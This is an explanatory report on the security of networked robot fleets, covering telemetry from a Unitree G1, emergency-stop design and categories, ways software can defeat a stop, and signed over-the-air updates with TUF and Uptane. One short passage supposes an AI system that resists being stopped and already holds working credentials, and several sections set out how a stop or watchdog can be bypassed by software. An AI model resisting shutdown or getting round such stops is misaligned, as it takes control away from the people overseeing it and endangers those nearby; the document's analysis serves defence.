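# Security of networked robot fleets: over-the-air updates, connectivity and the emergency stop

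## What does a robot fleet's network connection carry?

A robot fleet is a large number of robots that share software and a server, usually because one company made or runs them all. The maker or operator uses this fleet server to send the robots software and commands, and the robots send back data on their state and surroundings (telemetry). Robot vacuums, warehouse carriers, driverless taxis and humanoids all work roughly this way. This lets a company repair a fault in every robot it has sold without sending out a technician. It also gives whoever controls the server, lawfully or not, access to every robot in the fleet, and some robots are heavy enough to hurt people.

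### Inside a connected robot

The main computer is general-purpose and runs perception, planning and networking. Motor drives are the power electronics that turn its instructions into current for each joint or wheel. Radios (Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, sometimes a mobile-phone link) connect the robot to other devices and networks. Many robots built to work near people also have a safety controller, a separate and simpler computer or circuit whose only task is to bring the robot to a safe state. In a well-designed robot, the emergency stop button works through that controller or cuts the motors' power directly, and doesn't depend on the main computer.

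For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. He works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Behind the chest plate he found a board with an eight-core processor, memory, storage, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module and the motor-driver circuitry. The computer runs Linux, and one master program supervises 22 services. The service that controls walking runs on the same computer as the services that exchange messages with Unitree's servers.

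*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, identifies three things humanoids borrow from ordinary computing: Linux, the Robot Operating System (ROS, a framework through which a robot's programs pass messages to one another) and over-the-air (OTA) updates, meaning new software sent by radio or internet. Each adds the faults of networked computers to those the robot already has as a moving machine. The survey divides a humanoid into seven layers: the mechanical body, sensing, data processing, message-passing, decision-making, applications and the interface with people. Security problems clustered where one layer hands something to the next.

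### One robot's day

A new G1 has no Wi-Fi password stored, so the maker's app sends it one from the owner's phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link.

From then on the robot logs in automatically every time it starts. It brings up networking and the update services first, and the walking controller only later. Within about five seconds it has opened encrypted connections to Unitree's servers (one address for China, another for everywhere else), and it reconnects automatically if they drop. A home router or office firewall usually blocks incoming connections but allows outgoing ones, so the robot can connect from behind it, and Unitree can then send commands back over the open connection.

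The G1 is configured to send a report every 300 seconds. A sample report that Mayoral-Vilches captured contained battery voltages and charge, the robot's tilt and heading, motor positions and temperatures, the programs running, and processor and memory load. Each report is about 4.5 kilobytes.

He also writes that the robot transmits sound and pictures, but his measurements do not establish this. In a ten-minute capture, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another. That averages about 2.9 kilobits per second, which is less than an ordinary phone call uses, and video needs hundreds of times as much. He also gives a rate of about one megabit per second, which fits those byte counts only if it describes short bursts. The capture is therefore good evidence that the robot steadily reports its state. The G1 could send more, since it has microphones that listen continuously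 and software for streaming video to a remote server. The byte counts also exclude its conversation feature, which uses a separate connection.

During the day, the connection carries commands to the robot. The owner steers it from the app, over a link designed for live video, or speaks to it. If the robot gets stuck, a person elsewhere may take over the controls, which the industry calls teleoperation. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* lists teleoperators among the things the robotaxi company needs for its expansion.

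Warehouse and factory operators can buy or download software that does this for a mixed collection of robots. One example is OpenRobOps, an open-source program released by InOrbit.AI in September 2026. According to the company's announcement, carried in AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026), the program collects telemetry over unreliable networks, shows robots on a live map with their camera pictures, and lets a person drive one remotely. A lock ensures that only one operator controls the robot at a time. The program also implements ISO 21423, a forthcoming international standard for messages between industrial mobile robots and the software that manages them. A common standard makes it easier for one fleet server to direct robots from several makers, but it also means that an intruder on that server could reach more robots.

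At night, when nobody needs the robot, it can download a new version of its software, check that the file came from the maker, install it and restart. Unitree advertises "Continuous OTA Software Upgrade and Update" for the G1, but the ability to send updates doesn't guarantee that anyone sends them. The robot that Mayoral-Vilches examined in September 2025 ran a release of ROS 2 whose support had ended in May 2023.

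### Four kinds of traffic

The day's messages fall into four kinds, and different people can send them.

| Traffic | Direction | Who can normally send it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fleet server to robot | The maker; in some fleets the operator as well |
| Commands | Fleet server, app or remote driver to robot | The owner, the operator, the maker |
| Data | Robot to fleet server | The robot's own programs, as the maker configured them |
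| Robot to robot | Directly by radio, or through the server | Any robot that the others accept as one of the fleet |

Of everything in the table, software updates are the most useful to an intruder, because an update can change what the robot's software allows, including which commands it accepts and from whom. A command can only trigger what the installed software already allows.

Mayoral-Vilches found no setting on the G1 that turns the reporting off. Unitree encrypts the configuration files, and the master program restarts any telemetry service that a user shuts down. To stop the reporting, an owner has to block the robot's traffic at the network, or keep the robot off the network and lose the functions that need a server.

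Robots can coordinate without a direct link. Amazon directs its warehouse robots with DeepFleet, a set of AI models that Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) compares to the traffic lights of a congested city. Amazon says DeepFleet cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. If robots accept messages from one another, malicious software may be able to spread between them over a route that the fleet server does not monitor.

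All of this is two-way communication. A navigation satellite, by contrast, broadcasts the same signal to every receiver below it, including the G1's, and its operators learn nothing about who is listening. A maker could in principle broadcast updates, or even a stop command, but wouldn't know which robots had received them. Over a two-way link, the maker can see each robot's software version, address one robot or all of them, and notice when one fails to answer. The maker can also train one model on data from many robots and send the result back to all of them, which is called fleet learning. A forged broadcast can mislead every receiver in range, so one-way links can be attacked too, but a two-way link also gives an attacker feedback and a way to carry data out.

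### Control, signatures and numbered flaws

Firmware is software stored in a device to run its hardware. A robot usually has several pieces of firmware, since a motor drive, a battery controller and a camera may each have their own. The main computer also has a full operating system.

Linux gives ordinary programs limited rights and reserves full control for an administrator account named root. Someone with root access to a robot's main computer can read its files, replace its programs and falsify its telemetry. On the G1, they can also control the program that moves the legs. Root access doesn't automatically give them control of a safety controller with its own chip and firmware, which is a major reason to keep one separate.

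A digital signature lets a robot check where an update came from. The maker's software computes a short fingerprint of the update file, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and combines it with a secret number, the signing key, to produce the signature. Every robot holds a matching public key, which it can use to confirm that the signing key produced the signature, but which nobody can use to produce a new one. A robot that performs this check properly will reject a file that someone altered on the way. It will still accept a defective update that the maker signed, because the check does not test the update's quality, and it will accept any file that a thief signs with a stolen signing key.

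Researchers who find a security flaw in a product can have it listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, under a CVE number made up of a year and a serial number. Makers, customers and researchers can then use that number to identify the flaw. CVE-2025-38081, for instance, is a flaw in Linux code for a family of chips that includes the G1's processor. The code could reach past the hardware's limits because a check was missing. Mayoral-Vilches rates the flaw as high in severity, and the remedy is a corrected version of Linux. A CVE number doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw, and some weaknesses have no number. In the same list, he rates the processor's poorly documented start-up checks as critical, with no CVE attached, so counting CVEs is a poor way to compare the security of two robots.

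### How large the fleets are

Household robots ship in far larger numbers. Makers shipped 32.72 million home cleaning robots in 2025, according to *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) by the market-research firm IDC. In the second quarter of 2026, they shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums, three quarters of them from five makers, according to IDC data reported in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (박, 2026). Roborock, the largest, had 23.7%, or nearly 1.9 million robots in three months. Its competitor Dreame claims to have shipped more than 11 million in total. These shipment figures don't show how many robots still run or how many owners ever connected theirs.

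Amazon runs more than a million warehouse robots, according to company figures reported by Infobae. They work in more than 300 buildings (Ticong, 2025, *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*), and many of the mobile ones work in restricted areas away from staff (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*).

Robotaxi fleets are much smaller. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf adds that the company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026.

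Nobody has a firm number for humanoid robot shipments, though every count shows growth. In September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches described the market as "almost entirely hypothetical". For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a worldwide count of about 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The three research firms' counts for AgiBot, the market leader, range from 8,400 to 9,700 robots.

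Fleet size is a poor guide to danger. A few thousand cars on public roads could do a great deal of harm by moving, while robot vacuums are too small and weak to do much, even in a much larger fleet.

### Three separate worries

An outside attacker starts with no legitimate access and has to find a flaw, steal a credential or recruit an insider. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid when they surveyed the field in 2025, so much of the evidence about outside attackers has to come from other connected devices and researchers' demonstrations.

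A bad update from the maker can reach robots without anyone breaking into them. An engineer may have made a mistake, or someone inside the company, or with power over it, may have intended harm. The signature check offers no protection because the signature is valid, so the robots install the update as they should. The fault can reach the whole fleet within hours unless the maker sends the update to a few robots first.

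The remaining worry is an AI system that itself resists being stopped. The adversary would be the robot's own software, or a model running on the fleet server, and it would already have working credentials. Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on the G1 and set it the task of mapping Unitree's servers and identifying weaknesses in them. It did so using the robot's own files and connections, without tampering with anything. The experiment is evidence of what an AI agent can reach from inside a robot, but it leaves open whether any such system would act to keep itself running.

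## How does an emergency stop work, and what can defeat it?

An emergency stop protects people from intruders, bad updates and misbehaving AI systems only if it works without the robot's main computer, and some controls labeled "stop" need that computer to work.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the rules in *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850. A single human action must trigger the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. No start command may restart the stopped motion until someone resets the stop by hand. Nobody should have to weigh up the consequences before pressing the button. ISO also treats the emergency stop as a backup, so a maker can't use it to replace guards or sensors.

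### From the button to the motor

An emergency stop button is usually red on a yellow background. It contains two sets of electrical contacts, each in its own circuit, which engineers call a dual-channel design. While the robot runs, both sets are closed and a small current flows through each circuit. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and interrupts both currents, which stops the robot. A cut wire or a loose plug also stops the robot because it interrupts the current. Husarion's *EMU Configuration*, a manual for the emergency unit in the company's wheeled robots, describes an input of this kind for external stop buttons. An owner who doesn't use the input has to bridge it with a jumper before the robot will run.

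The two circuits lead to a safety relay or a safety controller. A safety relay is a simple switching device that opens its outputs when the current in either circuit stops. If a contact in one circuit has welded shut, the other circuit still stops the robot, and the relay detects the mismatch and blocks a restart. A safety controller does the same work with a program, usually on two processors that check each other. It can handle more inputs, such as a scanner that detects people or a sensor that measures speed. Unlike a plain relay, it also has firmware and settings that somebody could change.

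From there the signal goes to the motor drives. A drive turns a motor by switching current through its windings in a timed pattern, thousands of times a second. Safe torque off is a drive function that blocks the signals controlling this switching. Without them the motor cannot produce turning force, even if the drive still has electricity and the main computer commands the motor to move.

Safe torque off doesn't hold anything still, so a wheel can keep rolling and a raised arm can drop. Many robots therefore have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open, so they engage when power is lost. Husarion's robot brakes its wheels with its motors instead.

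The last step is the reset. The button stays in after a press until someone deliberately releases it. Under ISO 13850, releasing the button must not start the machine, only allow a separate command to start it. This lets someone check that the danger has passed before work resumes.

Separate stop wires to every drive would be bulky in a robot with dozens of joints. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses and factories. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) lists a protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT among Digit's safety features. The protocol sends stop signals over the same kind of data cable as ordinary motor commands. Each safety message includes a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents. A device that receives no valid message in time goes to its safe state. These checks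 catch accidental errors, but they don't prove who sent a message because they aren't digital signatures.

### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the motors' power, using definitions from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens | Matching drive function | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Safe torque off | Yes |
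| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, then their power goes off | Safe stop 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt and stay powered | Safe stop 2 | No |

*Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation* (D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues, 2021) lists only categories 0 and 1 in its summary of ISO 13850. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so the machine can resume at once. That suits a routine pause but makes category 2 a poor emergency stop, because a single wrong command could move the machine while someone has a hand in it.

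Category 1 is gentler than category 0, but it needs working control software for a moment longer. Drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches it to a function called SS1-t. The "t" stands for time. The drive starts a timer when the stop begins and removes the motor's torque when the timer runs out, whether or not the machine has slowed down. Faulty or hostile software can misuse that interval but can't extend it. If the timer is set to one second, a robot that keeps moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 1.5 m before its motors lose power, and then rolls on until friction or a brake stops it.

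### How often may a safety function fail?

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a (the least reliable) to e. Digit's safety controller supports functions at level d. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives the corresponding probability of a dangerous failure as between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to work when needed.

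At the worse end of that range, one robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure once every 114 years on average, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one every 100 hours. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because someone would find the fault before anyone needed the stop.

Experts still disagree about how strict the level should be for humanoids. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt argues that some settings may require level e, the highest, which allows a tenth of the failure rate of level d. He is the technology chief of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms that compete with humanoids for factory work, but his point about falling machines can be judged separately from that interest.

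The failure rate doesn't account for attacks. Engineers calculate it from how components wear out and break, assuming that different robots mostly fail at different times. An attacker, or a faulty update to the safety controller, could disable the same function in every robot at once. A level d rating therefore doesn't mean that a stop is secure. The rating also covers only one function, so a robot may have a level d stop button and a much less reliable system for detecting people.

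### A wire, a radio link and a message

One way to request a stop is to press a wired button, which is fixed to the robot or its surroundings and connects directly to the safety relay or controller. The button has no radio link to fail, but someone has to be close enough to press it.

A radio stop button lets a person stop the robot from a distance. The handset sends an "all well" message many times a second, and a watchdog in the robot's receiver triggers a stop if no valid message arrives within a set time. Pressing the button therefore stops the robot, but so does a flat handset battery or interference on the channel. In a good design, the receiver feeds the same safety circuit as the wired button. Husarion connects its remote stop buttons through the normally closed input described above.

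The weakest emergency stop is only a message sent over the network to the robot's main computer, so the robot keeps going if the message is lost. Someone taps "stop" in an app or on the fleet server's web page, and the main computer orders the drives to halt when it receives the command.

Some robots combine these designs. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot has a physical button on its rear that cuts power to the motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. It also has a software stop that works like a watchdog over an ordinary data connection. A program on the operator's tablet or another computer must check in regularly, and the robot turns off its motors if a check-in is late. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (over 18 hours), which would be too long for the watchdog to be of practical use.

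The delay before braking matters because the robot keeps moving at full speed during it. The total distance is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s², the second term is 1.5² ÷ 6, or 0.375 m. The delays below are illustrative.

| How the stop reaches the robot | Delay | Travel before braking | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired button | 20 ms | 0.03 m | About 0.4 m |
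| Radio button, signal lost, watchdog acts | 500 ms | 0.75 m | About 1.1 m |
| Message to the main computer, slow network | 2 s | 3 m | About 3.4 m |
| Message that never arrives | No limit | No limit | No limit |

These figures exclude the person's reaction time. The radio figure is a worst case, since a press that gets through normally triggers the stop well before the watchdog would. Cutting the watchdog timeout to 100 ms would reduce the total distance to about 0.5 m, but a brief burst of interference could then stop the robot, and people who have to restart a machine twenty times a day tend to look for ways around its safety system. Slowing the robot to 0.75 m/s also shortens the distance, to 0.47 m with the same 500 ms watchdog, which is not much more than with the wired button at full speed.

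All of this assumes the robot can brake as hard as planned. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for a legged robot, tells users to expect up to about a metre of travel on flat ground and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Unlike a four-wheeled cart, a humanoid falls if its motors lose power, because its computer has to keep correcting its joints to hold it upright.

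For someone standing beside a two-legged robot, a sudden loss of power could be worse than a bump from the moving robot, because the robot may fall. The German company Neura's two-legged 4NE1 weighs about 80 kg. A robot of that weight moving at 1.5 m/s has 90 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m when it topples, the fall releases about 630 joules, seven times as much. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injury from a humanoid, though few of the robots yet work close to people.

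According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, a remote stop was the only functional safety feature on Digit by the robot's third generation. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with it failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before its power goes off, including when it loses communication. The company still kept the robots it deployed behind physical barriers.

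Agility's experience also shows why a watchdog must be designed carefully for a balancing robot. A watchdog that cuts power when the signal disappears is usually safe on a wheeled cart, but on a humanoid it would let anyone who can interrupt the radio link knock the robot over.

Other makers bring their robots down in different ways. Spot can try to sit before its motors lose power, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends this because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. The stop button on Rainbow Robotics' legged robot makes the joints stiff and slow to move, so the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the company's app cuts all motor power, and the manual warns that the robot can then slide or roll on a slope. Neura says that 4NE1 will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. Dexmate, an American maker, avoids much of the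 problem by putting a humanoid's arms on a heavy wheeled base.

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may not create additional hazards. A category 0 stop is therefore hard to justify for a humanoid that needs power to stay up, because the robot could fall on someone. The standard doesn't allow category 2, which leaves category 1. In a category 1 stop, the balancing software has to keep working long enough to lower the robot. But that software often runs on the main computer, as it does on the Unitree G1, which is the part an intruder is most likely to control. A separate safety controller can still cut the power after a fixed time, but the robot falls if the main computer hasn't lowered it by then.

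No published ISO safety standard yet covers industrial robots of this kind. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, according to a BSI-hosted proposal for a new standard (BSI is the British standards body). The standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply in industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close that gap. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it by February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO's *Robotics*, the project's public entry, shows a committee draft under review. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported in September 2026 that the member countries had not yet voted. The organisers hope to publish the standard around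 May 2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't set rules for humanoids in homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls.

Agility wants to stop relying on barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that its new model, Digit 5, uses sensors and AI software to detect people, then moves away, stands still or sits down. Sitting down before anyone is close enough to get hurt is a sensible way to avoid falling on them. But customers won't get early access until the first half of 2027, so there is no independent record yet of how reliably it works. Agility's chief executive said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area.

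### Where software can interfere

An emergency stop can fail at six points between the button press and the restart. The table covers designs in which the wired and radio buttons both trigger safe torque off through a safety relay or controller, while a stop sent as a message relies on the main computer throughout.

| Point | Wired button | Radio button with watchdog | Message to the main computer |
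|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Not exposed to software | Interference can delay it until the watchdog acts; forged messages could delay it longer | Exposed |
| Decision | Exposed if someone can reprogram the safety controller | Exposed through the safety controller or the radio receiver | Exposed |
| Removal of power | Category 0: not exposed. Category 1: exposed until the timer runs out | Same as the wired button | Exposed |
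| Safety limits | The button doesn't need them, but automatic stops do | Exposed if software can change the timeout | Exposed |
| Status shown to the operator | Exposed on a screen, but anyone nearby can see whether the button is in | Exposed on a screen | Exposed |
| Restart | Exposed if software can clear the stop | Exposed if software, or a returning signal, can clear it | Exposed |

The stop request is the easiest part to interfere with when it crosses a network. A radio watchdog limits the damage if the receiver can tell genuine "all well" messages from forged or recorded ones. Spot sends a new number with each reply, and the next check-in must contain a simple transformation of that number. A correct check-in shows that the robot is hearing from a running program rather than a recording. It doesn't prove who is running the program, so Spot also requires a login.

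A watchdog that monitors the main computer also offers no protection against an intruder who controls that computer, because the intruder's software can keep sending the expected signal. Husarion's emergency unit, for example, stops the motors if the main computer stops communicating with it, which works well after a crash. The robot's software stop uses the same mechanism. When someone requests a stop in the web interface, the program on the main computer deliberately stops communicating with the emergency unit. If an intruder controls the main computer, someone has to press the physical button or a remote button wired to the emergency unit.

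A separate safety controller removes this dependence, but only if people can't reprogram it through the main computer or the network. In 2017, intruders reached such controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The move towards AI-based safety makes the separation harder to judge. A simple relay can't recognise a person in a camera picture, so Digit 5 uses a powerful Nvidia computer for the job. Nvidia says its system combines AI computing and safety on a single platform. That may be the only practical way to detect people reliably, but the safety software's isolation from everything else on the platform then has to be proven separately. The emergency stop button can still have its own circuit, however the robot detects people.

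A software command named "emergency stop" doesn't necessarily cut power. UFactory, which makes robot arms, offers a command called "emergency_stop". In *XArmAPI .emergency_stop() vs .motion_enable(false)*, a thread on the company's forum, a user observes that the arm stays under power to hold its position after this command. That makes it closer to a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 doesn't accept for emergencies. The command may be useful in normal work, but a programmer who used it in an emergency would be relying on the same software that might have caused the emergency.

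Safety limits are the settings that decide when an automatic stop happens, such as the maximum speed, the distance to keep from people or the watchdog's timeout. Changing one can weaken the protection without disabling any part of it, and the robot may look normal until someone steps in front of it. Husarion puts several of its settings on small physical switches under a cover inside the robot, which software can't move, while Spot's timeouts are in software. An update can also remove a safety requirement that an operator had depended on. Up to release 3.2, Spot's motors wouldn't power up until someone had configured the software stop, but from release 3.3 the robot can run without it. Boston Dynamics documents the change, and the physical button is separate from the software stop.

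False status information can lead a person to approach a robot that is ready to move, although it doesn't itself keep the robot moving. If the operator's screen displays what the main computer reports, an intruder on that computer can make the robot appear stopped. This can happen with all three designs, because the fault is in the display. A lamp wired directly to the safety circuit avoids this problem. Husarion's emergency unit has a relay output that changes when the stop is active, and an owner could connect a lamp to it.

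In Husarion's factory setting, a command from the main computer can clear an emergency stop once its cause has gone. The command fails while the emergency button is still pressed in, but after a stop with another cause, such as a motor fault that has passed, software can make the robot ready to move again with nobody beside it. A physical switch can be set to a stricter mode, in which someone must also reset the emergency button first. The same switch can also be set to clear the stop automatically, which Husarion calls the least safe option.

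Radio stop buttons need an extra rule because a machine could otherwise start moving when the signal returns. As D'Ascoli and colleagues quote it, ISO 13850 forbids a radio stop from clearing itself when power returns. Someone must first release the button on the handset. If that person can't see the whole area the button controls, there must also be a fixed reset on or near the machine, so that someone checks the area before the machine moves again.

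## How is an over-the-air update secured, and how does it still fail?

An over-the-air update can replace almost any program on a robot's main computer, including the balancing software that lowers a humanoid to the floor during a stop. On some robots it may also change the software in the motor drives or the safety controller. The robot therefore has to refuse software from anyone but its maker, and it has to recover when the maker's own software is bad. Digital signatures work fairly well for blocking outside software, but they do little to protect the robot from a bad update that its maker has signed.

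### From source code to a restarted robot

To fix a flaw in a walking robot, the maker's engineers correct the source code, and a build server combines it with code from outside suppliers into one large file, called an image. An intruder on the build server can add code to the image before anyone signs it. In 2020, SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, signed and distributed updates that intruders had altered during the build. As many as 18,000 customers may have installed them.

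Next the maker signs the image. A careful maker keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures but never releases the key. Someone who breaks into the maker's network may be able to sign images with the module while they have access, but they can't copy the key.

The maker then publishes the signed image on download servers, which it can rent from another company because the robot will check the file itself. The robot downloads the image in pieces so that a dropped connection doesn't force it to start again. It recomputes the file's fingerprint, checks the signature, and confirms that the image suits its hardware and isn't older than the version it already runs.

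The robot's storage usually has two partitions, each big enough for a complete system. The robot runs from one while it writes the new image to the other, so a power cut during the write leaves the running system intact.

A restart is riskier on a robot than on a phone because the robot has to be sitting or docked before its balancing software stops. During the restart, a small program called the bootloader checks the new system's signature before starting the system. In a well-designed robot, code fixed in the processor has already checked the bootloader. That code and the key it uses are called the root of trust because all the later checks depend on them.

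The new system then has a limited number of attempts to pass a set of tests. It might check that every motor responds, the cameras deliver pictures and the robot can reach the fleet server. If the tests succeed, the robot keeps the new version. If the system crashes or the tests fail, the bootloader goes back to the old partition. The connection test is easy to overlook, but a robot that can't reach its server can't be fixed over the air, even if it walks perfectly.

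A robot can't always return to its previous software when an update fails. Many devices keep a hardware counter that only goes up and refuse any version below it, so that an attacker can't reinstall old software with a known flaw. If the robot raises the counter before testing the new version, it can no longer go back to the old one. A motor drive may have room for only one copy of its firmware, so a power failure during writing can disable a joint. The main computer may also return to its old version while the drives keep their new one, and the two may not work together.

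### What one signature doesn't cover

An attacker who controls the network between a robot and its maker can't forge a signature, but can send an old image that has a valid signature and a publicly known flaw. A robot that stores its version number will reject an older image, but the attacker can still keep it from updating by answering every request with "nothing new".

The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of research that Justin Cappos and colleagues published in 2010, divides the signing of updates among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs a small document that the robot downloads along with the software.

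| Role | What its document contains | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that belong to each role, and how many of them must sign | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each software file | Forged software |
| Snapshot | The versions of the targets documents that belong together | Mismatched software |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot, with an expiry date that is soon | Outdated or withheld software |

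A robot leaves the factory with a trusted root document. When it looks for an update, it requests a newer root, which it accepts only if enough keys from the old root and enough from the new one have signed it. It then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets document in that order, checking each one, and downloads the software. The robot rejects a forged file because it doesn't match the fingerprint in the targets document, an outdated document because its version number is lower than the stored one, and a mix of documents from two releases because they don't match the snapshot.

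Withheld updates are harder to deal with. If the timestamp expires after a day and no fresh one arrives, the robot can detect the problem and raise an alarm, but TUF can't get the update past whoever is blocking it. The robot also needs a trustworthy clock, because an attacker who sets the clock back can make an expired document look fresh.

The timestamp key has to be on a connected computer because it signs a new document every day or every hour. That makes it the easiest key to steal, but under TUF a thief who has only this key can keep robots on their present version and can't install anything. The root and targets keys sign less often, so the maker can keep them offline in a safe.

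Uptane adapts TUF to cars. A modern car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Robots have a similar problem with their drives, battery controllers and cameras. Uptane uses two repositories, which are servers that hold software and signed documents:

- The image repository lists all the software the maker has approved. The maker signs its main documents with offline keys.
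- The director repository works online. Each car sends it a signed list of what it has installed, and the director replies with signed instructions for that car.

A component that makes the full set of checks installs a file only if both repositories list the same fingerprint. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore withhold updates or choose a combination of the maker's genuine files that works badly together, but can't add a file. Someone who steals the offline image keys can't get a car to install a file unless the director also lists it.

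Uptane lets small processors that can't do all this checking check only the director's signature and leave the rest to a stronger computer in the vehicle. In a robot, that would normally be the exposed main computer. A motor drive that checked only the director's signature would accept forged firmware from someone who controlled the main computer and had the director's key. For parts that affect stopping, it's worth paying for a processor that can do the full check.

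### How much do several keys help?

TUF lets a maker require several keys for one signature. Suppose a maker has three keys, each with a 5% chance of theft over some period, and the thefts are independent. With one key in use, an attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If robots demand signatures from any two of the three, the attacker needs at least two keys:

chance = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

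So the rule cuts the risk to about a seventh, and the maker can still issue updates if it loses one key. Requiring all three keys would cut the chance of theft to about 0.01%, but one broken hardware module would then stop all updates until somebody replaced the key.

The independence is doubtful. The same administrator may have set up all three keys, the keys may sit in security modules of the same model with the same flaw, and the people who hold them may all rely on the same build server. If that server produces an altered image, all three people may sign it in good faith, and an attacker doesn't need to steal a key. Suppose that one percentage point of each key's 5% risk comes from events that expose all three keys together. The chance of losing two or more then roughly doubles, from 0.7% to about 1.5%. A maker therefore gains more by giving its keys to people who rely on separate systems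 than by adding a fourth key with the same weaknesses.

### What is known about humanoids

Surve and colleagues list firmware tampering among the hardware threats to humanoids. They cite research on industrial robot controllers in which altered firmware and settings compromised basic safety properties. They also list secure boot, the chain of start-up checks described above, among the available defences.

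That is evidence of what can happen when a controller accepts altered firmware, but it is weak evidence of how many humanoids would accept it, because an industrial arm's controller and a humanoid's computer may check their software quite differently. The survey drew on a search of four databases for papers that mentioned humanoid, social or service robots together with security, cybersecurity, adversarial methods or attacks. Of the 530 papers found, 150 were read in full and 89 were kept. None of the search terms concerned firmware or updates, so the survey could also easily have missed a good study of update security in some other kind of machine.

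They also scored three robots, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit, by weighing 39 attacks against 35 defences, and got scores from 39.9% to 79.5%. They tested the scoring with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show whether a score is stable, but not whether a robot would reject a forged update. Finding that out requires trying one on the robot. Mayoral-Vilches's examination of the G1, which included its start-up checks, is closer to the right kind of evidence, though it covers one model.

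### Genuine updates that broke things

Some of the largest update failures involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a new file of detection rules to its program that watches Windows computers for signs of intrusion. The file made the program look for a 21st value where it had received only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that already had it crashed every time they started, so they couldn't stay connected long enough to download a fix. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

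The file contained data for the program to use, not a new version of the program. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent rule files to everyone at once. After the failure, it began releasing rule files in stages too. Robot makers could easily make the same mistake, since a fleet server also sends out maps, speed settings and AI models. A wrong number in a settings file can do as much damage as a bug in the walking software, so settings files need the same tests and cautious release.

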